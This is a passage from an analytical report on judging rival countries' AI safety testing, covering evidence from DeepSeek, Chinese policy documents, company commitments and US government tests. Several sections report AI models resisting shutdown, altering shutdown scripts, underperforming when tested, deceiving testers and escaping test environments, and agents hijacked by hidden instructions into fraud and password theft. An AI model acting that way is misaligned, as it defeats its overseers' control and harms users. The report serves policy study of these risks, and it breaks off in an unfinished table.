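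Suppose, again only as an illustration, that the report was three times as likely to appear if DeepSeek tested seriously as if it did not. An analyst who had used the top row of the table would raise the probability of serious testing from 49% to about 74%. One who had used the bottom row would raise it from 9% to about 23%, and would still think that DeepSeek probably did not test seriously. The report would not settle their disagreement, which came from their different assumptions about silence.

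DeepSeek's later conduct makes the report more believable. It commissioned Concordia AI's tests, which covered loss of control, cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and harmful manipulation, and it published its policy on severe risks in December 2026. But both came more than a year after the report, so DeepSeek may have started testing only after the newspaper said it already did.

The Chinese business outlet Yicai opened its article on the new policy, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), by saying that DeepSeek had "also begun" to pay attention to the risk of losing control of AI (translated). If the South China Morning Post was right, the company had already begun by September 2025. Chinese journalists can mistake the date of a publication for the date of the work behind it as easily as American analysts can.

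DeepSeek's policy suggests that outsiders may still never see the safety evidence for its most dangerous models, even when it releases them. For models that match or exceed the world's best in a given area of risk, DeepSeek says it will release the weights only if tests show a sufficient margin of safety. 刘 reported that the company will record this finding internally.

### Statements that may be meant to deceive

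The example in the table assumed that a developer that does not test never publishes a result. In practice, a careless company could run one easy test and publish the flattering score. If serious testers published 5% of the time and careless ones 2% of the time, a published result would have a likelihood ratio of 2.5. It would raise a 50% probability that the developer tests seriously to about 71%, which is useful evidence but far from proof.

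A company can mislead with accurate results by choosing which tests to publish. When the US government's testing centre CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4, NIST reported that the model did better on the tests DeepSeek had published than on CAISI's own. The model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier by DeepSeek's figures, but about level with one released eight months earlier by CAISI's, which included tests that are not public. Choosing benchmarks on which the model does well would be enough to produce such a gap. These were tests of capability, but a company can choose its safety tests in the same way.

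DeepSeek has also been accused of outright deception. According to The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on advanced Nvidia chips inside China, apparently in breach of US export controls. The official said that DeepSeek planned to claim publicly that it had used Huawei's chips, and might remove technical traces of the American ones. If true, this is a reason to be careful with the company's public statements, at least where the truth would get it into legal trouble. But the official was unnamed and worked for a government that was trying to restrict Chinese access to those chips, which gave the official some reason to make the accusation even on weak evidence. The accusation is therefore weaker evidence of deception than it first appears.

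Actions that a deceiver would be reluctant to take are better evidence than declarations that safety matters, which any company can make. One such action is letting an outsider publish whatever it finds. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) stated that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings and that the two sides had agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. Some of the results reflected badly on DeepSeek, including the attempts to avoid shutdown. A company that expected very bad results would have been less likely to accept those terms, so accepting them is evidence in DeepSeek's favour. That evidence is weakened because DeepSeek chose the evaluator and may already have known from its own tests roughly what Concordia would find.

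Documents written for other audiences can also be evidence of a rival's priorities. After DeepSeek said in June 2026 that it would at least double the size of every department, The Strategist, a site run by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, used the company's job adverts in this way. A company has a reason to describe its jobs accurately, even if it knows that foreigners are reading, because false adverts attract the wrong applicants.

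The adverts still need interpreting. The institute saw in them heavier investment in frontier models and a turn towards commercial products. One was for data engineers who could "discover attack surfaces and construct attack paths in real-world products" to train a coding agent. Those skills would be useful for building a hacking tool, finding a customer's weak points before criminals do, or testing whether a model is too dangerous to release. This advert therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence about safety practice. An advert for someone to test whether models resist shutdown would be much more diagnostic, because a company with no interest in the question would be unlikely to pay someone to study it.

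### Several reports from one source

Bayes' rule lets an analyst multiply the likelihood ratios of several pieces of evidence only if each piece adds information that the others don't contain. Two independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, would raise a 50% probability to about 94%. If the second report is a rewrite of the first, the probability should rise only to 80%, as it would from the first report alone.

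The news about DeepSeek's private tests shows how easy it is to count the same evidence more than once. A search will turn up the South China Morning Post's report, the article by Chang and Hsiao, CoinCentral's article, and a repost of CoinCentral's article on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. CoinCentral's summary of its article contains the phrase "sources told us", which reads like original reporting. CoinCentral does not name the Post, but its story seems to be based on the Post's report, so all four pages probably depend on the same one or two people.

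The SemiAnalysis count spread through Reuters in the same way, and the story changed in the retelling. ПРАЙМ's *Reuters* (2026), from a Russian business news agency, had a headline saying that Chinese AI giants were hiding the truth about their safety tests (translated). Three days later, Antipov (2026) published *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* on a Russian cybersecurity site, with a headline saying that China had thrown out the safety rules to beat Silicon Valley. Its summary said that nine of the 857 releases had received a public risk assessment before launch and that the rest "did not wait".

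These two headlines contradict each other, since a company can't hide the results of tests it never ran. Neither follows from the count. Yet a reader who saw both could easily remember them as two separate reports that Chinese developers behave badly. A government analyst can make a similar mistake after seeing the same figure in a news summary, a think-tank report and a colleague's memo.

The defence is to trace each report to its original source. Stan's account of Concordia AI's tests retold a South China Morning Post article, but anyone can check it against Concordia's own report. The original source of the 2025 story is a person whom nobody outside the newspaper can question.

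The 813 silent releases raise the same problem less obviously. Suppose one company releases ten models without publishing anything, and the analyst gives each silence a ratio of 0.5. Multiplying the ten ratios would lower a 50% probability of serious testing to about 0.1%. But if the company decided once that it would never publish safety results, all ten silences come from that decision and provide no more evidence than the first, so the probability should fall only to 33%. The SemiAnalysis count covers nine companies, so it may reflect closer to nine decisions than 813.

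### Military and secret programmes

Nearly all of this evidence concerns companies that sell products or give away their models. The AI system that most worries a foreign government might belong to an army or an intelligence service and might never be released.

*China's Mythos Moment*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, sketched three scenarios for what could happen once a Chinese laboratory builds a match for Mythos, the Anthropic model that can find security flaws and carry out cyberattacks. The developer might release the model with little interference, ministries might get access first and trusted companies later, or the model might stay inside laboratories and ministries while outsiders hear only rumours of it. ChinaTalk did not offer these scenarios as evidence that such a model exists. But in the third scenario, a count of published safety tests would miss the model that mattered most.

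Public companies are still some guide to secret programmes if the two share staff, methods or rules. They are a better guide the more closely their practices are correlated. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a military programme has a 60% chance of being careful if the country's public companies are careful, and a 40% chance if they are not. An analyst who is 50% sure that the companies are careful would put the chance that the military programme is careful at 50%. If excellent new evidence then made the analyst 90% sure about the companies, the chance for the military programme would rise only to 58%.

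Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a secret programme is more or less careful than an open one. A secret programme has no outside testers, peer reviewers or customers to complain, and its managers can hide accidents. But it may face less pressure to release a product before a competitor does, and commanders usually want weapons they can control. The Soviet Union came to control its nuclear weapons very tightly without telling Washington how. Unlike a warhead, though, an AI system may copy itself or learn to behave differently when tested, so a military that handles warheads carefully could still misjudge it.

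Analysts in Beijing have the same problem. They can read hundreds of pages about the safety of Anthropic's and OpenAI's products and learn little about classified American work.

### Russia

Much less evidence is available about Russia. Its best-known AI developers are the state-controlled bank Sber and the technology company Yandex, and both offer models to the public. There seems to be no equivalent of the SemiAnalysis count for them, and no outside assessment of a leading Russian model like the one Concordia AI made of DeepSeek's. It is not publicly known how much either company tests for loss of control. Even less is known about Russian military AI, and the companies' practices may not reflect the military's.

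Other material can't make up for the lack of evidence about Russian developers. The two Russian headlines about China show how Russian editors presented an American firm's figures. An analyst could read contempt for safety into the second headline, but neither contains anything about how Russian developers test their own models. Russia's record with nuclear weapons is much better documented, but different institutions built that system, mostly decades ago, for a different technology. Evidence about Chinese companies can't fill the gap either, because the incentives that keep those companies quiet come from Chinese regulators and investors.

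Silence is also weaker evidence in Russia's case, because fewer people follow Russian AI. Several organisations follow Chinese AI closely and translate what Chinese developers and officials write. If a Russian laboratory published a careful safety report in Russian, Western analysts might take a long time to notice it.

When the likelihood ratio of all the available evidence is close to 1, the posterior odds are close to the prior odds. A confident statement that Russian developers are reckless, or that they must worry about losing control as much as anyone else, therefore mostly reflects what the speaker already believed. An analyst who has to give a figure should say that it is almost entirely a prior and name the evidence that would change it, such as a published test result or an account from someone who has worked on safety at Sber or Yandex.

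## Do rivals mean the same thing by AI safety?

An analyst who obtains a Chinese laboratory's safety results still has to work out what the laboratory was testing for. A company that says it has tested a model for *anquan* (安全) may have looked for resistance to shutdown, leaks of customers' data or forbidden political content. An American who reads the word as "safety" will probably think of the tests that American laboratories run. Analysts can thus adopt the likeness claim, that rivals understand alignment and loss of control much as Western developers do, without anyone having argued for it.

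### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security". English speakers generally use "safety" for protection against accidents and unintended harm, and "security" for protection against people who mean harm, such as spies and hackers. Chinese writers can make the same distinction, but they usually do it by adding a word, as in *guojia anquan* (national security) and *wangluo anquan* (cybersecurity), or leave it to the context.

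The cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a guidance document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, uses both translations of anquan, with "safety" in the English title and "Cybersecurity" in the committee's English name. Cowhig's (2026) translation of an essay by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, also switches between the two. Its title calls for a "Strong Security Barrier" for AI, and a few paragraphs later it says AI's development should be "safe". The second phrase comes from a stock official formula that uses anquan in Chinese.

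"Safety" and "security" are both correct translations, but each leads readers to expect only part of what the document covers. TC260 included, under the English heading "Inherent safety risks of AI", the danger that some countries will use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software, which few Americans would call a safety risk. But a reader who had seen "security" on the cover would not expect the passages on models that refuse to shut down.

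The word itself reveals little about how Chinese people think. German also has a single word, *Sicherheit*, for safety and security, and nobody concludes that German engineers confuse accidents with deliberate attacks. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, English speakers took this as a change of priorities, yet a Chinese translator could use anquan in both names. To find out what the word means in a Chinese text, an analyst has to look at which harms the text describes, what "losing control" means in it, and who should have control according to it. Three sets of official statements from 2026 are rather different in these respects.

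### Which harms come first

Chen runs the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The essay appeared on 13 September 2026 in a magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长* (2026), on a Chinese financial news site, lists the essay's six risks in order. The first is to political security, because hostile forces can use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict. The second is AI-assisted cyberattacks, where Chen named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage. The other four are espionage, foreign monopolies on technology, strain on social governance, and changes in warfare.

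The six risks do not include an AI system escaping human control. English-language readers could get quite different impressions of the essay from the headlines alone. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) named the first risk, while China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) did not mention it.

Chen's job is to catch spies and protect the political system, and the head of an American intelligence agency would probably also begin with foreign interference and cyberattacks. A reader who ignores Chen's post could easily conclude from his list that Beijing worries about its grip on power and hardly at all about dangerous machines. Treating the list as evidence of how Chinese people think about AI, without considering his post, is the fundamental attribution error again. Chen should be compared with American security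 officials rather than with safety researchers at Anthropic. Those officials also worry about foreign disinformation, but unlike Chen, they are not officially responsible for protecting one party's hold on power.

TC260 released the Framework the day after Chen's essay appeared. TC260 had worked with research institutes and companies under the internet regulator's guidance, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The Framework sorts risks into those within the technology, those from its use, and those it creates for society more widely. Its principles make innovation and development "the first priority" (translated) and also call for prompt action on dangers to the public's rights, the public interest, national security and human survival.

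The Framework's emphasis has changed with each version, as Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, explained in a state television interview, 央视新闻's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The 2024 version concentrated on flaws in the technology and risks in its use, and the 2025 version added wider effects, such as those on jobs and ethics. The new version pays more attention to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

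Xi Jinping's statements are broader and vaguer. 人民日报's *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026) quoted Xi as saying that work on AI's potential risks should protect the people's interests and national security. 人民日报's *以系统思维筑牢智能时代网络安全人民防线* (2026) reported that Xi asked, in a speech on 17 July 2026, how humans should get along with machines once machines begin to think. When the state news agency Xinhua explained the speech in *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), its examples of neglected risks were biased algorithms, information bubbles and misuse of data, although Xi's question sounds like one about superhuman AI.

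### What it means to lose control

The Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), can describe a skidding car as well as a machine that stops responding to commands. TC260 applied it to AI agents and described behaviour that any Western safety researcher would recognise. A model may take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide its capabilities, or refuse a user's instructions. The committee cited industry reports of models altering or disabling a shutdown script to continue a task, deliberately doing worse when they detected a test, and breaking out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores.

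The Framework's preface describes AI as already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps make better AI. It asks whether the speed and direction of this process could go beyond what humans can predict and control.

TC260 also used the Chinese term for alignment, *duiqi* (对齐). The committee warned that a model will not properly absorb safety rules if developers do too little alignment during training, and an American developer would agree. It also warned that bad training data could upset a model's values and lead it to produce illegal information, which in China includes much political speech that American law allows. A model that reliably censors such speech as its developers intend is well aligned in that respect. Engineers in the two countries could therefore use the same methods, and even agree on what counts as success, while training their models to behave differently.

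Xi has said that AI must always remain under human control, and has called for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to support this. The Framework repeats his phrase about human control almost exactly. An analyst who finds the phrase in both places should not count it twice, since a committee working under a government regulator would normally repeat the leader's language. The examples of models resisting shutdown are better evidence of what worried the committee, because it could have repeated the phrase without them.

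In Chen's six risks, control mostly means the state's control over people and information. Chen comes closest to describing a runaway machine when warning about "lobster", the nickname of an open-source agent that became popular in China in early 2026. An outsider could remotely take over the agent's power to manage a user's device, in which case the user would lose control to another person rather than to the agent.

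### Who is to hold control

Chen's remedies give the state the leading role. According to China Daily's summary, they include closer coordination between government departments, stronger security reviews, a platform for supervising AI security, and new laws on developing and using AI.

The Framework gives companies more to do. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), officials and experts said that the government sets rules and monitors risks, while companies have the main responsibility from a product's design until its withdrawal. Li Yangchun, whose institute worked on the Framework, said that companies' own assessments would be combined with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. Many Western specialists recommend a similar approach.

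The Framework is still only a plan and is not binding, although Wen pointed out that regulators can use it as a yardstick, which gives companies a reason to follow it. An official from the internet regulator's data centre acknowledged that China still needed to build up regular testing for polluted training data, hidden backdoors and weak guardrails.

The term "human control" does not specify which humans should be in charge. A ruling party that wants to stay in power and a scientist who fears a takeover by machines have different worries, but both need models that do as they are told, so a model that rewrites its own shutdown script is a problem for both. Their interests diverge when a model obeys perfectly and its owner uses it to watch or silence people. The party may then think human control has worked, while many Western critics would call the result unsafe.

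In his speech, Xi also urged countries to oppose overusing national security arguments in AI and putting one's own security above that of others. He was presumably criticizing American restrictions on technology, and he again used the word anquan for security.

### Control against speed

Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argued in September 2026 that Americans weigh speed against safety, asking how much to slow down so that a model does no harm. In Lee's view, Chinese officials weigh speed against control, asking how quickly AI can spread before the authorities lose control of it.

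The official statements fit this in part. Some present good control as a way to let AI go faster. Xi compared AI to a legendary horse that can cover a thousand li in a day, and wanted it to run both fast and steadily. Xinhua's commentary explained that making AI trustworthy was not meant to put it in shackles. TC260 recommended regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test new products under supervision with some room for mistakes.

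But the contrast is overstated if it implies that the Chinese debate leaves out safety in the Western sense. Resistance to shutdown is a problem of both safety and control, and "loss of control" is a standard term among Western researchers. Lee's distinction is more useful as a guess about which arguments will persuade Chinese officials. If it is right, they may have little interest in a general slowdown for the sake of safety but be willing to discuss how to interrupt an agent that has stopped obeying. Negotiators could test this fairly easily by raising both subjects.

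### What the two countries' documents have in common

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made a more systematic comparison in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. The documents included laws, standards, company white papers and papers that accompanied new models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to see what each side told its audience at home.

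The researchers read the documents line by line and labelled 430 passages by the risk or type of governance they discussed. For each topic, two of them separately judged how far the countries agreed, then settled any differences by discussion. "Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the material agreed, and "weak" meant that most of it pointed to different understandings or emphases.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
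|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing different groups together |
| Moderate | Poor performance in changed conditions; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing; watermarks; tests of models, including simulated attacks |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

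This is good evidence that the two countries have something in common. But they agree most strongly on matters that almost any government would endorse, and the middle row shows a disagreement that matters a great deal for dangerous AI. CAICT, the government-affiliated body that tests Chinese models, placed hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused instead on how much AI would help someone build a weapon, compared with what the internet already offered. A filter that blocks forbidden questions might be enough under CAICT's approach but not under the order's.

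Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about models that act on their own, copy themselves or evade human oversight, but far more discussion of these risks in the United States. The claim that the two countries view AI safety alike was therefore weakest on the risks that most worry Western alignment researchers.

The comparison has limits, some of which the team acknowledged. The team did not measure how consistently different people applied the labels. The sample included 13 documents from Chinese companies but only three from American ones. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order.

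Official positions in both countries have also changed since then. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and the new administration avoided the word "safety". TC260 has published its examples of models deceiving testers and refusing to shut down. An analyst who relied on the 2024 documents would now overstate official American concern about AI safety and miss some of China's.

### China's AI safety network

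People in China who share Western researchers' fears also gained an official platform in February 2025, when they launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. Its Chinese name puts development before anquan (safety or security), the reverse of the English order.

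*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the institute's origins through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and news items. The people behind the institute include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist; and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet. The institute is a network of existing organisations centred on Tsinghua University. CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence are also members.

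The network exists mainly to represent China in international discussions, and also advises the government. In mid-2025 it did not seem set up to test Chinese models itself, unlike the British and American institutes, which tested models from their own countries. Some of its members already ran tests, including for catastrophic risks, but the quality of those tests was sometimes unclear.

Singer and colleagues thought the experts were genuinely worried about catastrophe, but that the government's support probably came more from its wish to join international discussions. CnAISDA is therefore good evidence that some influential Chinese scientists and former officials think about loss of control much as their Western colleagues do. It is weaker evidence about the leadership's views, and weaker still about those of the companies that build the models.

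### Does China want human-level AI?

Americans who talk about an AI race often assume that China is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Zilan Qian and Matt Sheehan, who both write about Chinese AI, have stressed how China's approach differs from America's. Official plans partly support this view. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called for AI development that puts practical applications first, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). Cowhig described the government's "AI Plus" initiative as an effort to spread AI through the economy, scientific research, public services and everyday life. A leadership with these aims might prefer cheap, adequate models in wide use to a single, much more capable model in a laboratory.

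Some of the companies seem to have other ambitions. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has named AGI as the company's goal in interviews since 2023. Martin Chorzempa's description of Chinese laboratories as fast followers, quoted earlier, also suggests that they will try to build whatever the Americans build, even if official plans are mostly about factories and hospitals.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because one is mainly about the leadership and the other about a few companies. The remaining dispute is over whether the leadership or the companies will decide where China's scarce advanced chips go. Neither kind of evidence is very diagnostic, because a founder may talk about AGI to attract talented researchers, and a plan for the whole economy would discuss factories and hospitals even if the leadership were also paying for a secret AGI project.

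Whether China is seeking AGI also matters less for safety than people on either side tend to assume. A company that aims only to sell office software can still build an agent that resists shutdown, and TC260's examples came from models that already existed. So it would be a mistake to infer that China has no control problem because it isn't seeking AGI, or that DeepSeek must share Western fears about AGI because it wants to build it.

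### When difference becomes the assumption

Analysts who learn that anquan isn't quite "safety" and that Chinese officials worry about political stability may overcorrect and treat every Chinese statement about AI risk as a statement about censorship. Team B made a similar leap about the Soviet Union.

News coverage can encourage either error. In September 2026, two Singaporean outlets, The Straits Times and CNA, both ran an article headlined *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The Straits Times opened by saying that Chinese policymakers were preparing for "some of the same risks" that Anthropic's researchers had warned about. CNA's summary contrasted American debate about threats to humanity with Chinese policymakers who largely see AI as "powerful but governable". Someone who read only the Straits Times opening might think that the two countries agree,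 while the CNA summary alone might suggest that Beijing is relaxed about the danger. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a government that thinks it can manage a danger has good reason to prepare for it.

Assuming that rivals mean something different by AI safety also causes practical problems. American negotiators who expect their Chinese counterparts to care only about political content may never bring up agents that deceive their testers, and may then take the silence as proof that they were right. Someone who read Chen's six risks on 13 September 2026 and concluded that Chinese officials weren't thinking about such agents would have been proved wrong by the following evening.

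## Are rivals as reckless as is often assumed?

In American debates, the claim that rivals are reckless usually comes up in arguments about how fast AI development should go. Many people who want to keep the present pace cite China as the reason, and many who would prefer to slow down say China makes that impossible.

### The argument that China will not slow down

The strongest form of the argument is that an American slowdown wouldn't slow the technology. Chinese laboratories would keep working, catch up and then build the first systems able to escape human control. They would test less, and might publish the weights, which nobody could then withdraw. The danger would remain, and America would have lost its lead and its influence over how people build AI.

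Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment is sceptical of much American talk about a race, but he told Thompson that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both might be better off if both slowed down, but each has reason to fear slowing down alone.

Senior politicians made versions of the argument in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to slow the rate of progress. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, relayed Reuters reports of two of them. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would cost the United States its competitive edge over China, and that AI companies can regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted laboratories to be accountable for what they create, but also thought it important to stay ahead of China. In August, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called for "actions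 that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", which Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quoted as part of a growing race narrative.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the policy that follows from this the "Regulation Sacrifice": giving up safety oversight to win the race. One of Abiri's objections is that leads in AI do not last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. If leads are this short, a country gains little by deregulating, but a country that paused alone would also be overtaken quickly.

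The argument treats three claims as one: that China will not accept a pause, that its developers take fewer precautions than American ones, and that they do not care about catastrophe. Any of these could be true without the others. A government could be careful and still refuse to pause while it was behind, and a company could fear catastrophe and still test badly because it had too few staff. Johnson's remark about competitiveness depends only on the claim about a pause. The view that slowing down would make the world less safe usually depends on the claim about precautions too.

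The size of the difference in precautions also matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if America races, 4% if it slows down and keeps its lead, and 16% if it slows down and China overtakes it. Slowing down alone reduces the danger only if China is less than 50% likely to overtake. If the Chinese figure is 12% instead of 16%, slowing down alone helps as long as China is less than 75% likely to overtake. If it is 10%, the same as when America races, slowing down alone helps unless China is certain to overtake. This calculation leaves out reasons to fear a Chinese lead that do not depend on how careful Chinese developers are, such as military power.

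### Would China accept a pause?

Influential people in China have publicly rejected calls to slow frontier AI research. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and opposed restrictions that hold back AI "because of one concern or another" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Before Presidents Trump and Xi met in September, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported that neither leader seemed interested in a slowdown.

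China would therefore probably have refused the pause that American executives were proposing in 2026, but its refusal would be weak evidence of how careful it is. A pause would have frozen China in second place while American export controls continued to limit its supply of chips, and most governments in that position would refuse whether or not they worried about AI. The American government wasn't offering a pause either, and an analyst in Beijing could make the same argument about America, citing Johnson as proof that it will not slow down.

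A government can also reject a general pause but accept limits on particular dangers. Gao thought regulation should focus on making AI systems trustworthy. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that after the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and China's official account mentioned keeping AI under human control. Trump gave no details, but Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI should not act on its own in major military actions. Nobody yet knows which other limits China would accept, or whether it would keep to this one.

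People also disagree about how hard China is racing. Rendall and colleagues judged that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people). But at least one leading company, DeepSeek, says its goal is human-level AI. China is well behind in chips and data centres, so an observer could easily mistake a laboratory that can't get enough chips for one that has chosen to go slowly.

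### What Chinese rules require before release

Chinese developers cannot release whatever they like, at least to the Chinese public, because the government regulates the services they offer there. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) described how the rules came about. In April 2023 the internet regulator proposed that developers guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and of everything their models produced, which no developer could have done. Chinese scholars objected publicly, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the regulator softened the rules before issuing them that July.

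The final rules, known as the Interim Measures, are still binding, which few AI rules elsewhere were at the time. A company that offers a service open to the public and able to influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the regulator. In 2024 the standards committee TC260 published a technical document that sets numerical thresholds for the assessment. A company must draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer.

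Most of those 31 risks concern forbidden political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights. A model could pass every test and still be able to break into a computer network. The Measures also exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China, so they do not cover a dangerous model that its developer has not released.

In July 2026, a contributor to ChinaTalk wrote that the Chinese government did not seem to monitor new models for their ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Two of the strongest Chinese models of that summer, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, came out without any visible official scrutiny. The contributor thought developers often talk informally with regulators, so some checking may happen out of sight. By then the White House, fearing cyberattacks, had begun to vet the most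 powerful American models before release, in what the newsletter called a "de facto" licensing regime. Chinese rules hardly address cyberattacks.

Chinese companies seem to respond to the rules they have. When the US testing centre CAISI examined Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, NIST reported that the model was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Moonshot may have trained it to satisfy the regulator in the language most Chinese users speak, or the model may have picked up the pattern from censored Chinese text. If Moonshot censored the model's Chinese answers deliberately, a Chinese rule on hacking ability would probably change models too.

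Chinese officials have announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI, Thorbecke reported. For now, testing for the most serious dangers is mostly voluntary, so a careless company can opt out of most of it. CAICT, the government-affiliated testing body, for example, invited companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments and planned to issue certificates and publish results, according to ChinAI.

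### Promises by companies and laboratories

Zhipu, now also called Z.ai, made the strongest early promise when it signed the Seoul Commitments in 2024. The signatories agreed to decide in advance which levels of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. They were also supposed to publish their plans before the February 2025 Paris summit. Zhipu missed that deadline, as did some Western signatories.

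Zhipu's later conduct has been mixed. When it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it published many capability scores but no results on cyberattack ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Thorbecke noted that it carried out security reviews for the next version, GLM-5.3, before releasing the weights in stages. A staged release lets a company stop if it finds a problem, although it can't take back what it has already released.

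In December 2024, a larger group of 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed domestic safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. They promised to have safety teams, to test models by attacking them and to be more open about risks. These promises resemble the Seoul commitments but are vaguer about when a company must stop. Nobody can enforce either set, so a signature is only slightly better evidence than any other statement that safety matters.

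In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published the most detailed early Chinese plan, a framework with two thresholds, together with Concordia AI. If a model crosses the yellow line, an early warning, its developer should add safeguards and restrict access. If it crosses the red line, which marks an intolerable risk, the developer should suspend release or further development. Western frameworks generally work in much the same way.

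The laboratory also tested leading models against its thresholds. None had crossed a red line, but most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. This is good evidence that skilled people in China were measuring catastrophic risks by mid-2025. However, the laboratory cannot make DeepSeek or Moonshot apply its thresholds.

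### Moonshot's removal of hacking material

In October 2026, Moonshot deliberately made its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, worse at hacking before publishing the weights, which was a greater sacrifice than making a promise.

Maier (2026) reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed its models becoming better at finding and exploiting security flaws as it trained them more, though it had not set out to build a hacking tool. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in two later stages of training and removed this material from both, keeping ordinary programming tasks. It then tested whether the model could take over real software, such as the Linux kernel, through recently disclosed flaws, given the source code and a short hint. A version trained with the security material succeeded on 90.5% of tasks within three attempts, compared with 81.0% for the released version.

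The cut was small compared with the progress Moonshot had made. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Anyone with the weights can also train the model further, which might restore some of what Moonshot took out. Someone judging only how safe the released model is would not be much reassured.

The experiment is more favourable as evidence about the company. Moonshot had to train a second version to make the comparison, gave up some performance and then published a figure, 81%, that makes its model look dangerous. A company that didn't care about misuse would be unlikely to do all of this, although one worried about regulators or foreign customers might. The numbers come from Moonshot's own private test, so outsiders can't check them.

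Moonshot decides whether to release a model by comparing it with competitors' models. It does not want its open models to extend what AI can do in hacking, and says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This rule lets the company release a more dangerous model whenever its competitors do. The rule makes sense if a new open model adds little danger once similar closed ones exist. But a closed model's developer can block a criminal's account, while Moonshot cannot cut off someone who has downloaded the weights.

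### Independent tests of Chinese models

Outside testers have found large gaps between Chinese and American models, and also large gaps among the Chinese ones.

CAISI's 2025 comparison, the source of the 94% and 8% figures cited earlier, also measured hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an agent reads. Agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and stole passwords.

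CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, and the announcement of these results quoted the Commerce Secretary saying that they showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". That would be a reason to distrust the centre if it only ever found fault with Chinese models. But its tests of GLM-5.2 the following July included some good results:

| What CAISI tested | How GLM-5.2 did |
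|---|---|
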